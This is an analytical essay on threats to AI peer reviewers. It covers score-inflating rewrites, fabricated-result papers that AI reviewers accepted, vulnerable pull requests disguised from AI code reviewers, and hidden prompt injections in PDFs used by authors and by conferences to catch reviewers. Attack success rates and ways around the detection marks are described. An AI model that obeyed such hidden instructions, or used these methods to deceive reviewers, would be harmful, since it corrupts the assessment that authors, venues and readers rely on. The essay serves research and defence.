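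Luck doesn't explain the gains. Scores from three reviews of the same paper had an average standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the model. Choosing the best of several versions would still favour versions with lucky scores, but the revised papers also scored better with models that weren't used to choose them. On a subset of papers, the mean gain was 1.42 when the same model revised and reviewed the paper, and 0.88 when a different model reviewed it.

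Yang and colleagues also compared their method with three simpler ones. They reproduced Baumann and colleagues' single rewrite and Masahiro Kaneko's repeated search, which rewords only the abstract. The third method, which they call a research agent, revised the whole paper over eight rounds with the same number of reviews. It used a fixed set of common edits, such as rewriting the abstract and expanding the discussion, and was not told to manipulate the reviewer.

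| Method | Mean gain, Sonnet 4 | Mean gain, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewording of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Research agent | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial repackaging | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The research agent is the most revealing of these because it was only revising in response to feedback, yet it achieved more than half of the full attack's gain with both reviewers. An author who repeatedly asks a chatbot to review his draft and fixes the problems it lists is doing much the same thing, and may think of himself as conscientious. For those who hold this view, that makes the threat worse, because authors could distort the results without anyone intending to cheat. It also makes "attacker" an awkward word for many of the people involved.

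When a paper's weaknesses came from real gaps in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are still somewhat sensitive to missing evidence. These scores are just below a 6, so rewording alone would usually not earn such papers a favourable recommendation.

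### More praise, but not always less criticism

Yang and colleagues describe AI reviewers as "easier to impress than to convince". Their judge model rated changes in praise and criticism separately. Praise grew in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. In 18.4% of all rounds, praise grew and criticism became harsher. Criticism also became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose, so new praise could outweigh it.

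Trying to explain away a flaw may backfire by drawing attention to it. In the experiment, the program discarded any revision that made matters worse. An author who submits once, to a reviewer he can't consult beforehand, can't test and discard revisions this way. If these results carry over to him, he would do better to emphasise his paper's strengths than to argue with criticisms he expects.

One weakness in this measurement is that the judge was always Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers, although the paper describes the judge as a different model from the reviewer and the attacker. They did test the judge on pairs of human reviews that rated the same ICLR paper at least three points apart. Without seeing the ratings, it correctly identified the review with more praise or harsher criticism in 85% to 97% of cases. So it can probably tell the direction of a change, at least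 when the change is large, but many changes between rounds would have been smaller.

### A paper that rose from 3 to 6

Yang and colleagues describe in detail one case involving a paper that proposed a way to measure how well a dimensionality-reduction method preserves information. Such methods compress data with many variables into a few, for instance to plot it. The paper tested the measure on five methods and two datasets.

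Sonnet 4.5 gave the original a 3, which means reject, and listed five strengths and six weaknesses. After the revisions it gave the paper a 6. The datasets, methods and numerical results were the same as before. This is what happened to the six criticisms:

| Criticism of the original | Change to the paper | New review |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with other measures from information theory | Explains why one such comparison would be impractical | Milder: mentions the explanation but still wants a comparison |
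| Only two datasets | Describes them as "complementary data regimes" | Milder: still calls the scope narrow, but elsewhere praises the validation |
| Theory not rigorously established | Restates a known relationship as a formal proposition | Milder: asks for deeper theory |
| No analysis of computational cost | Adds an analysis | Gone |
| Results closely track those of an existing measure | Presents the new measure as a complement to it | Gone |
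| No clear guidance for users | Expands the discussion and admits some limitations | Reversed: praises practical usefulness |

The praise changed too. In the original review, the AI reviewer wrote that the paper addressed a genuine gap. In the new one, it wrote that the paper was the first to address a fundamental gap, which repeated the paper's new description of itself. A reviewer has to check that factual claim against earlier work, but the AI reviewer seems to have accepted the claim without checking it.

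The new review also contained two criticisms missing from the original. The revised paper had disclosed both as limitations, which resembles the tactic Ye and colleagues studied.

Yang and colleagues go too far when they say that the revisions resolved none of the six weaknesses at the level of scientific content. One weakness was the lack of an analysis of computational cost, and the new version contained one. Unless that analysis was wrong, the reviewer was right to drop the complaint. It was also reasonable to soften a criticism after reading why a comparison would be impractical, and the reviewer still requested the comparison.

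The two datasets are better evidence. Calling them complementary tells the reader little about whether the measure works in general, yet the new review described the experimental validation as comprehensive. Similarly, the proposition only stated a known relationship formally, but it earned the paper credit for theory. The proposition is also hard to reconcile with the rules of the experiment, which place equations and proofs in the fixed zone. The program seems to have treated those rules as a ban on changing existing equations and proofs, but not on adding new ones.

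This is only one case, and the paper's three-point gain was more than twice the average for Sonnet 4.5. It shows how a reviewer can mistake a better description for better evidence, but not how much of the average gain came from this mistake.

### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

Some of these gains may be deserved. A paper is more useful when it explains its contribution well, and reviewers often ask authors to improve their explanations. An AI reviewer that raises its score after such an improvement may be working properly.

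Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable, but they have two replies. First, nobody checked the laundered papers, so the model was free to add whatever seemed likely to raise the reviewer's score. Second, if many authors used the same tools, papers would grow more alike. In their sample, abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar after laundering, by a standard measure of similarity between texts. This would harm science even if every rewrite were an improvement, but it doesn't show that any single paper got a higher score than it deserved.

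Yang and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They accept that clearer writing can justify a better review, but argue that the gains they measured are too large and of the wrong kind. In the case study, Sonnet 4.5 gave separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, and all three rose from 2 to 3 out of 4. Clearer writing should raise the presentation mark, but it is harder to see why soundness should rise when the evidence for the paper's claims was the same. This suggests that asking for separate marks is not enough to keep the writing from affecting the soundness mark. Yang and colleagues recommend that an AI reviewer assess soundness from the methods, experiments and results before it judges the writing.

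They also compare kinds of edit. The program kept 30.8% of all revisions. It kept 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper against earlier work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion of results, but only 27.8% of those that polished sentences and 29.8% of those that tidied tables. If AI reviewers were simply rewarding good prose, polishing should have helped more.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Most rounds probably combined several kinds of edit, chosen in response to particular complaints, so an edit could get credit for the effects of others made alongside it. Reframing also didn't always do better than polishing. The program kept 40.0% of the revisions that removed self-critical words such as "modest" and "preliminary", which Yang and colleagues class as surface editing. It kept 37.4% of those that rewrote the abstract and 36.8% of those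 that improved the list of contributions, both of which they class as reframing.

Even a perfect experiment on this point would not fully answer the objection, because reframing can be a real improvement. A reader who learns exactly how a method differs from earlier ones can better judge whether it is new. Yang and colleagues concede that the same edit to a related-work section may describe a paper fairly or exaggerate its novelty, and that nobody can tell which from the text alone, so someone has to compare the description with the science.

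Scores from human experts for both versions of each paper would be the most useful evidence, but neither research team collected them. If experts also raised their scores by a point, the AI reviewers would be responding to something people value or sharing a weakness people have. If the experts' scores stayed the same, the gains would look much more like manipulation.

Yang and colleagues did ask people whether the revisions had preserved the scientific content, which is a narrower question. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. They rated each pair on five aspects, from 0 for a material difference to 2 for the same content. The experimental setup averaged 1.93 and the method 1.87, so these had largely stayed the same. Results and evidence averaged 1.60. The conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97, so the annotators typically saw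 at least a partial difference in what the two versions claimed.

Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the researchers' standard for preserved content. They still conclude that the scientific content stayed the same, because the lowest marks were for claims rather than methods. But reviewers have to assess a paper's claims too. If a revision claims more on the same evidence, a careful reviewer might well lower the score, and an AI reviewer that raises it is making a more serious mistake than rewarding good style. That would make the attack more worrying than the researchers suggest, but it would also mean that the attack changes more than presentation.

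The annotators' verdict also weakens the claim that this attacker breaks no rules. Venues let authors reorganise, clarify and emphasise, but they don't permit claims that the evidence can't support. Some of the 21 kinds of edit are doubtful for another reason. One removes anything that would obviously damage the review, including direct admissions that the experiments are insufficient. An author can make that edit without changing any numbers, so it stays within the zones. But if the admission was a reader's only way to learn of the problem, removing it conceals a flaw.

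## The view that concealed flaws and invented results are the main threat

On a third view, authors who change or conceal the evidence itself pose the most serious threat, because an AI reviewer normally sees only what the document reports.

If two laboratories submit identical reports of an experiment that only one of them ran, the AI reviewer receives the same input both times, so its scores differ only by random variation. A more capable model couldn't tell the reports apart without information from outside the document, such as the raw data.

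A hidden instruction may get a weak but honest paper published, whereas an invented result puts a false claim into the literature, where other researchers may build on it. To judge the merit V of a paper with invented results, experts would have to know what the author did, because they could also be fooled if they read only the document.

### Omitting, disguising and inventing

Imagine a study that tests a new method on three datasets and finds that it fails on the third. The author can deal with the failure dishonestly in three ways:

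- He can omit it by reporting only the first two datasets. Every sentence in the paper may still be true.
- He can disguise it by including the third result but describing it so that readers overlook it or misjudge its importance.
- He can invent support by reporting a success on the third dataset, or on a fourth that he never tested.

Disguising a flaw is similar to the reframing of limitations discussed in the previous section. It goes further when the description misleads readers about the evidence.

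All three acts require control of the paper's content, which every author has, but none requires knowledge of the reviewer. By contrast, a hidden instruction fails if the extraction software drops it or the model ignores it, and the largest gains from rewording came from repeated trial reviews. An omitted result is missing, and an invented one present, whichever model or reviewing prompt the venue uses. Disguise depends more on the reader, because one model may check a claim that another accepts, so knowing the model could help an author choose the wording.

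An author who conceals flaws or invents results has to know the subject well enough to recognise which flaw a reviewer would care about and what a believable result would look like. A language model can now supply much of that knowledge.

### Papers without experiments

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case, in which papers reported experiments nobody had run. They had GPT-5 take a topic in AI research, make up data, draw figures from it and write a complete paper. They gave it no information about the reviewers and no feedback from them. They also excluded prompt injection, forged documents such as ethics approvals, and collusion between author and reviewer.

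Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper once. They saw only the paper and couldn't run code or search the literature. Five sets of papers used different strategies to make the invented evidence persuasive, and a sixth combined them all.

| Strategy | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
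| Exceptionally large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| A show of statistical rigour | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a subtle gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The papers that claimed an implausibly good result did best, even though such a result might have made the reviewers suspicious. Papers that combined all five strategies had a lower acceptance rate and drew more concerns.

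### What the calibration shows

AI reviewers often score generously, so Jiang and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on real submissions. They had the same three models review 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, sampled to match the scores and decisions of the full set. A threshold of 7 came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of 31.73%. They estimated that the conference had accepted at least half of the genuine submissions that scored at or above the looser threshold of 6.667.

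The 82% in the paper's abstract uses the looser threshold. The two thresholds are as close as they can be, because the final score is the average of three reviewers' whole-number scores. One extra point from one reviewer moves a paper from 6.667 to 7.

The calibration addresses a problem in Keuper's study, where several models accepted almost everything. At a threshold of 7, this panel would accept roughly a third of genuine submissions, yet it accepted two thirds of the fabricated papers that claimed exceptional gains. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because a bound from Jiang and colleagues implies that an acceptance rate measured on 200 papers should be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. Even the least successful group of fabricated papers had a 32% acceptance rate, about the same as genuine submissions.

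But the calibration doesn't show that ICLR would have accepted these papers. Matching an acceptance rate only sets how many papers the panel accepts, and a panel that chose at random could match it too. The looser threshold does use human decisions, but only on genuine papers. No human experts reviewed the fabricated ones, and the same score may mean something different for a paper whose experiments were never run.

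Jiang and colleagues also had no comparison set in which GPT-5 wrote up real results, so they measured f(x′) without an honest original x to compare it with. OpenAI made the model that wrote the papers and the three that reviewed them, and language models tend to favour text like their own. Some of the high acceptance rate may therefore come from GPT-5's prose rather than the invented evidence.

### Reviewers that noticed a problem and accepted anyway

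The reviewers sometimes raised integrity concerns and still gave accepting scores. Depending on the strategy, o3 raised a concern about 26% to 51% of the papers, then gave an accepting score to 26% to 52% of those. For o4-mini, the share of flagged papers with accepting scores was 50% to 100%, but it raised concerns about fewer than 9% of papers, so these figures come from very few cases. An editor who read the comments might act on such a warning, but it would be missed at a venue that used only the scores.

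Jiang and colleagues then asked the models directly whether papers contained fabricated or unsupported material. They used 100 papers, half of them genuine ICLR submissions, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, depending on the model and the prompt.

The best result came from o3 when it wrote a review and judged fabrication together, flagging 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the genuine ones. At these rates, if ten of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag about eight of them and roughly 445 genuine ones. When o3 judged fabrication without writing a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the genuine ones.

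Adding the fabrication check to the review did not make the panel stricter. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These acceptance rates appear to cover all 100 papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have gone to genuine ones.

### Counting the flaws a reviewer reports

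Acceptance rates are a poor measure of success for an attacker who wants a particular flaw to go unreported. An AI reviewer can miss the flaw but recommend rejection for another reason, or report it and still recommend acceptance. Score-based measures are more useful for studying attackers with other goals.

A better measure here is the share of known flaws that the AI reviewer reports. The experimenter starts with a document whose flaws he already knows and has the AI reviewer assess it before and after the edit. If K is the number of known flaws and r(x) is the number that the review of x correctly names, the edit lowers the share by

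r(x)/K − r(x′)/K.

For example, suppose ten papers contain 20 known flaws in total. The AI reviewer names 12 of them (60%) when it reads the original papers and 5 (25%) when it reads the edited ones. The edits have lowered the share of flaws it names by 35 percentage points, even if the average score hasn't changed.

The list of flaws has to describe the study rather than the text, and it must stay the same after the author edits the paper. If an author fabricates a missing control experiment, the paper no longer shows the gap, but the study still lacks the control. The flaw stays on the list, and the attacker succeeds if the reviewer stops reporting it.

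A reviewer that complained about everything would find every flaw, so an experimenter also has to count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counts them on clean papers, and also tests reviewers on papers with planted errors such as wrong calculations and unsupported citations. It leaves out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because they are harder to quantify and generally have no clear right answer. This is a reasonable choice, but the benchmark therefore provides little evidence about omission, the easiest of the three acts to commit.

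*Tampered ML* (2026) comes close to a before-and-after design by pairing each original experiment proposal with a tampered version and a description of the flaw, but it uses proposals rather than finished papers.

AI reviewers may miss most flaws even when nobody tries to hide them. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each containing one deliberate error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system listed the error among the paper's weaknesses 27% of the time. Three systems built on a much larger general-purpose model did so 15% to 21% of the time. The best system sometimes recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

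Low baseline detection rates cause a problem like the one with generous scores. An author gains little by disguising a flaw that the reviewer would miss about three times out of four anyway, so a study that starts from a 27% detection rate can find only a small effect. The reviewing prompt can change the baseline. *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of planted errors, cites a 2023 study by Liu and Shah, who found that models detected flaws better when the prompt asked for errors than when it asked for a general review.

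### Vulnerabilities that pass code review

Concealed flaws are easier to study in software because researchers can often prove that a flaw exists by running the code. Contributors to a software project submit pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a title and description, and many projects now have an AI reviewer check them. A malicious contributor wants the project to accept a change that contains a vulnerability.

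*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this attacker controls the changed code, its description, and any comments, documentation or tests he adds, but not the rest of the project or the reviewing system. He succeeds if he introduces a vulnerability, or leaves one unfixed, and the review fails to identify it clearly. This threat model is almost the same as the one for a paper's author, and it uses the measure of success defined above.

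PRGuard's developers compared their system with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. In 17 of these, a reviewer could point to unsafe code or to a safeguard that the change removed. CodeRabbit blocked 15 of the 17 and named the vulnerability in 13. In the other 14, the code lacked a safeguard that it needed. Both systems blocked nine of these, but CodeRabbit named the vulnerability in only three, while PRGuard named it in nine. The comparison is biased towards PRGuard because a version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities.

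So in at least six cases, CodeRabbit blocked a change without naming the missing safeguard. A contributor could fix only what it complained about and resubmit the change with the vulnerability intact. A missing safeguard is like an omitted experiment in a paper, because neither leaves a line that a reviewer can point to.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tests disguise by keeping each vulnerable code change the same and varying only its description. The attacker has contributor access but makes one attempt and gets no feedback. Eight models reviewed about 1,000 of these pull requests, with a prompt that didn't mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust. Some weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the changes when the description relied on outside facts they couldn't check, but did better when they could compare its claims with the code.

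The clearest evidence that the description can decide the outcome comes from GLM-5, an open model. When it approved a change under the type of description that deceived it most, it rejected the same code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time. The rejection rates would probably be higher for ordinary attacks, because Melo and colleagues removed changes that two cheaper models both rejected.

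*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, had AI agents hide exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied rewording.) The attacker wrote the code, the comments and the messages describing each change, but never saw the reviewer's prompt. The reviewers could do more than those in the earlier studies. They could run the code and had to repair any defect they found, and an attack counted as caught only if the exploit no longer worked after the repair.

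Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the 1,088 valid attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88%, and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The attacker's task made a large difference to the share of attacks that still worked after the review:

| Attacker's task | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change, written from a task description | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One change, with the project's real fix to imitate | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
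| A bug spread over a long series of real changes | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

These detection rates are far higher than those for planted errors in papers, but the reviewers had advantages that an AI reviewer of papers usually lacks. They were prompted to look for one class of defect, and they could run the code to test their suspicions. Innocent material still made the bugs harder to find. On one set of 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the relevant changes and 80% when it saw the full series.

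GPT-6-Sol's misses resemble CodeRabbit's. In 79% of its misses, GPT-6-Sol rejected the change but edited the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, so the high detection rates may have come with more false alarms.

### Whether this is just ordinary fraud

A critic can object that none of this is specific to AI. Authors concealed and invented results long before language models existed. Human reviewers also usually see only the document, so they would give the same verdict on two identical reports even if one were dishonest. On this argument, a threat model for AI reviewers should concentrate on attacks that wouldn't work on a person, such as hidden instructions, and leave fraud to the people who already investigate it.

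The evidence can't rule out this view. *BadScientist* has no human reviews of its fabricated papers, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers are easier to deceive than people.

The reply is that automation changes how much time fraud takes and how much of it people can produce. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven AI research systems 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and asked them to write a complete research report supporting each one. The systems almost never refused outright, and their average time per report ranged from 210 to 835 seconds. But GPT-5.4, the model behind six of the seven systems, also judged how persuasive the reports were, and the study didn't put the reports through peer review.

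Code review offers a similar contrast. The attacker who put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression tools used in Linux, needed more than two years to do it. To spread bugs over a long series of changes, the AI agents in *CyberDual* typically produced tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per attack, which costs little. But this comparison exaggerates the saving, because the xz attacker spent years making honest contributions, while the agents in the experiment got maintenance work without having to earn anyone's trust.

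When fabricating a paper takes little effort, an attacker can submit many and tolerate most being rejected. Suppose a fabricated paper has a 5% chance of acceptance. Someone who writes one by hand will probably have it rejected, but someone who generates 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the decisions are independent. In their survey of the arms race between AI-written papers and AI reviewers, Wang and colleagues argue that the production of papers and reviews can grow quickly while checking the evidence still takes a lot of work. They also do not treat a demonstration that something is possible as evidence that it is common. None of these experiments shows that authors are submitting fabricated papers in bulk.

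The argument that automation makes deception easier is most convincing for invented results. An author who makes up an experiment has to keep the data, figures and text consistent with one another, and models can now do that work. Leaving out a failed experiment has never taken any effort, so automation makes it almost no easier. The threat from omission depends mainly on whether an AI reviewer would request the missing experiment as often as a human expert would, and benchmarks that don't test for missing controls can't measure that.

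## The view that hidden instructions can be a defence

A fourth view holds that some hidden instructions are defences rather than attacks. When a venue bans AI reviewing, a reviewer who secretly gives a paper to a chatbot breaks the venue's rules, and the author may have done nothing wrong. Hidden text in the paper can stop or expose that reviewer.

Teachers already use the same trick. Lin describes essay assignments that contain invisible instructions to include odd words such as "banana", which then appear in the work of students who give the assignment to a chatbot.

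### Making the model decline or leave a mark

Besides Exploit, in which the author seeks a favourable review, Collu and colleagues describe two goals that an honest author might have. In the first, Ignore, the venue forbids AI reviewing, but the author suspects that some reviewers will do it anyway. He hides text that makes the chatbot return something useless, hoping the reviewer will give up on the chatbot and read the paper.

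In the second goal, which they call Detect, the author wants the chatbot's review to contain a sign that he can recognise later but the reviewer won't notice. The sign has to show that a model processed the PDF, because some venues let reviewers use a chatbot to polish a review they wrote themselves.

For Ignore, ordering the model not to write a review rarely worked, probably because the order contradicted the reviewer's request. Collu and colleagues had more success distracting the model. On every page they hid an unrelated statement that the model's safety training would lead it to treat as urgent. GPT-4o did not produce a valid review in any of the 1,040 trials. The distraction probably worked because of the model's safety training, which a jailbreaker would try to get around.

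Detect was less reliable. One version asked the model to replace two common letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, and GPT-4o did so in 78% of its reviews. Another asked it to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem, which it did in only 35%. The theorem rate ranged from 3% on one paper to 80% on another. The Cyrillic letters reach the author only if the reviewer copies the chatbot's text. The theorem could survive even if the reviewer rewrites the text in his own words, as long as he doesn't know the paper well enough to see that the theorem is out of place.

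An author who sets such a trap also has a stake in the result. He can report a marked review that recommends rejection and keep quiet about one that recommends acceptance. Ignore gives him less opportunity to do this, but it leaves no evidence, and the reviewer can try another chatbot.

### Whether demands for praise were traps

After hidden prompts were discovered in arXiv papers in July 2025, one author defended his prompt as a counter to lazy reviewers. By his account, the prompt was a honeypot, which in security means bait that exposes whoever takes it. Keuper calls the general idea "revenge" by authors who suspect that a model wrote their reviews.

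Lin replies that a trap doesn't need to ask for praise. A genuine trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as telling the model to review a completely different paper. None of the 18 papers on his list did this.

A hidden request for praise is also a poor way to catch reviewers who use chatbots. Chatbots often praise papers without being told to, and human reviewers write favourable reviews too, so an author could hardly use a favourable review to prove that a model wrote it. A review with no criticism at all would be more suspicious, but GPT-4o did not follow an instruction to leave criticism out. Even if the trap worked, the author would have a reason not to report the review, because it was favourable.

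None of this proves what any author intended. An author could have believed he was setting a trap and still have chosen wording that benefited him. Lin avoids the question of intent and classifies the prompts as a questionable research practice, a less serious category than deliberate fraud.

The same excuse has appeared in court. Search Engine Journal reports that a man suing a bariatric surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion in July 2026 with hidden text telling any AI model to agree with the filing. He later called it an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The judge sanctioned him, reasoning that a party must make any attempt to influence a decision openly, where the other side can respond, and that this attempt was improper even though it failed. A hidden request for a harmless codeword would have tested for AI use just as well.

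Lin recommends that journals themselves plant harmless hidden instructions, such as the Cyrillic substitution, to catch reviewers who use AI without permission.

### How ICML marked its submissions

ICML 2026 did this on a large scale. It assigned its conservative rule, which allows no AI use, only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. It then added hidden instructions to the PDF of every submission for a model to include two phrases in its review. ICML had drawn the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000.

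ICML flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each case. ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

ICML gave the heaviest penalty to reciprocal reviewers, whom authors designate to review other papers in return for having their own reviewed. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented. The other 108 had no active submission to reject. Since most papers in the field have several authors, the penalty probably also affected many people who had followed the rules. ICML had warned in an earlier post on its reviewing policies that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected.

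The count is a poor measure of how many reviewers broke the rule. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. A reviewer could also find the hidden text and remove it, or reword the review. The method was publicly known for almost the entire reviewing period, so ICML believes it may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

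### The chance of a false accusation

ICML adapted its method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary detectors look for features typical of AI writing, so a person who naturally writes that way would be accused repeatedly. To avoid this, Rao and colleagues have the organisers choose the telltale phrase at random. If a reviewer doesn't know which phrase was chosen, his style can make him more likely to match it only if he uses more of the possible phrases.

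To see how this protects an honest reviewer, suppose that the organisers draw two different phrases from a dictionary of N, with every pair equally likely, and flag a review only if it contains both. Suppose also that the reviewer wrote the review without seeing the hidden text, and that it happens to contain m phrases from the dictionary. The chance that it contains both chosen phrases is

m(m − 1) / N(N − 1).

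With N = 170,000, there are about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A review that contains ten dictionary phrases contains 45 of these pairs, so the chance of a false match is about one in 320 million. For a long review with 100 dictionary phrases, the chance is about one in 2.9 million.

The chance of a false match grows with the number of reviews a conference tests. If 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, ICML had roughly 80,000. If humans had written all of them and each contained ten dictionary phrases, the chance of even one false match would have been at most 80,000 times one in 320 million, or about one in 4,000. ICML puts the actual figure for the reviews under its conservative rule at one in 10,000. If each paper had carried one phrase instead of two, the same assumptions would give about five false matches.

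Organisers can put an upper limit on the chance of any false match without guessing how many dictionary phrases a typical review contains. Rao and colleagues analyse a version that uses one phrase per review. Organisers count every appearance of every possible phrase in all the reviews before they look at which phrase belonged to which paper. The upper limit is that total divided by the size of the dictionary. If it is too high, they set aside the reviews or phrases responsible for most of the matches. Rao and colleagues' tests produced no false positives on more than 10,000 reviews of papers without hidden text.

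These figures cover only coincidental matches. A reviewer who discovered the hidden text might quote it in a complaint, which is one reason ICML had people check every case. A reviewer might also pick up the phrases from a colleague's AI-written review of the same paper, since ICML chose one pair of phrases per paper. A match also can't show how much of the work the model did. ICML says only that the reviewer used a model at some point while composing the review, which is enough to establish a violation under a rule that bans all AI use. It makes no claim about the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

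### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading submissions to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. Its organisers also hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes what happened when reviewers found the instructions.

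Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and doing so revealed some of the hidden text. He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers say they have told every reviewer who reported hidden text not to penalise the paper.

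Auer also objects on principle, arguing that a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. She calls the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and puts too much blame on reviewers.

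Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, says ICML's action had "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of copied AI reviews. He also helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge. But his side has a good answer to the complaint about trust, which is that authors have to trust reviewers too, and hundreds of ICML reviewers had broken an explicit promise.

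The critics have a stronger case on secrecy. The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. But ICML caught 795 reviews with a publicly known method. A venue could announce that it marks papers and keep only the phrases secret. A reviewer in Auer's position would then have another explanation for what he saw.

Secrecy also makes the evidence harder to judge. One of the reported NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write. Ordinary wording is not a problem if the organisers choose phrases at random from a large dictionary and require a second match. But if Atito's four papers contained the same phrases as well as the same surrounding instruction, the calculation for ICML wouldn't apply, and a match would be much weaker evidence of AI use.

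### Attack and defence in one experiment

Torrielli and colleagues tested both uses of hidden text on the same systems. Their study, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026, collected 42,000 outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini using 100 real papers, according to Search Engine Journal. Some hidden instructions pushed the review in a positive or negative direction. Others, which Torrielli and colleagues call integrity probes, were for organisers to use against reviewers. One made the model refuse the task, another inserted Cyrillic letters, and a third sent the reviewer to a web address that would alert the organiser when opened.

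| Hidden instruction | Purpose | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the review positive | Attack | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Refuse to review | Defence | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Send the reviewer to a link | Defence | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Insert Cyrillic letters | Defence | 94.27% | 88.17% |

The rates measure how often the model followed the hidden instruction. A link catches a reviewer only if the reviewer follows it. An earlier preprint of the work, based on 5,600 trials, reported lower overall rates of 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini, so the exact numbers evidently depend on the set-up.

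On both chatbots, the attack and the defence both relied on the models' failure to separate a paper from instructions inside it. A chatbot that ignored all instructions in uploaded papers would block a dishonest author's hidden instructions, but it would also stop producing the phrases that ICML searched for.

The overlap has also confused the evidence. Lin cites a 98.6% success rate to show how effective attacks on AI reviewers can be, but the figure comes from Rao and colleagues, who measured how often models included a made-up citation as a mark. Asking a model to add a citation is a much smaller request than asking it to change its verdict.

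### The reviewer as adversary

Treating the reviewer as the adversary changes almost every part of the threat model.

| | Author as adversary | Reviewer as adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A better verdict from the AI reviewer | To pass off a model's review as his own |
| What he can change | The document, before he submits it | His copy of the document, the reviewing prompt, the model, and the review before he files it |
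| What he usually doesn't know | The model and the reviewing prompt | The chosen phrases, and perhaps that the venue marks papers at all |
| What limits him | Few attempts, and human readers who may notice | The time he is willing to spend, and the risk to his own papers |
| Who defends | The venue | The venue, or the author under Ignore and Detect |

Like the author before it, the venue must write an instruction for a model it can't choose, to be read alongside a prompt it hasn't seen. The reviewer controls much more than an author does, and he acts last. He can inspect the file, try several chatbots and edit their output.

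This defence works mainly because its adversary, the reviewer, wants to save effort. Some effort may not be enough to avoid detection. When Rao and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the marked reviews, over 94% kept the mark. But a reviewer who reads the chatbot's review closely and rewrites it himself has a good chance of escaping detection. He will also have done some of the work the rule was meant to make him do, though he may still have adopted the model's opinion.

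An author succeeds when hidden text raises the score, so that f(x′) exceeds f(x), whereas a venue's mark should change only the review's wording and leave f(x′) about equal to f(x). That isn't guaranteed, because most of the hidden texts in Sahoo and colleagues' experiments raised one open model's acceptance rate by the same amount. ICML reports how often models followed its instructions but doesn't compare scores. Any change in scores would matter because ICML marked every paper, so the hidden text also reached the chatbots of reviewers whom its permissive rule allowed to use a model.

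### Who made the edit, and with what authority

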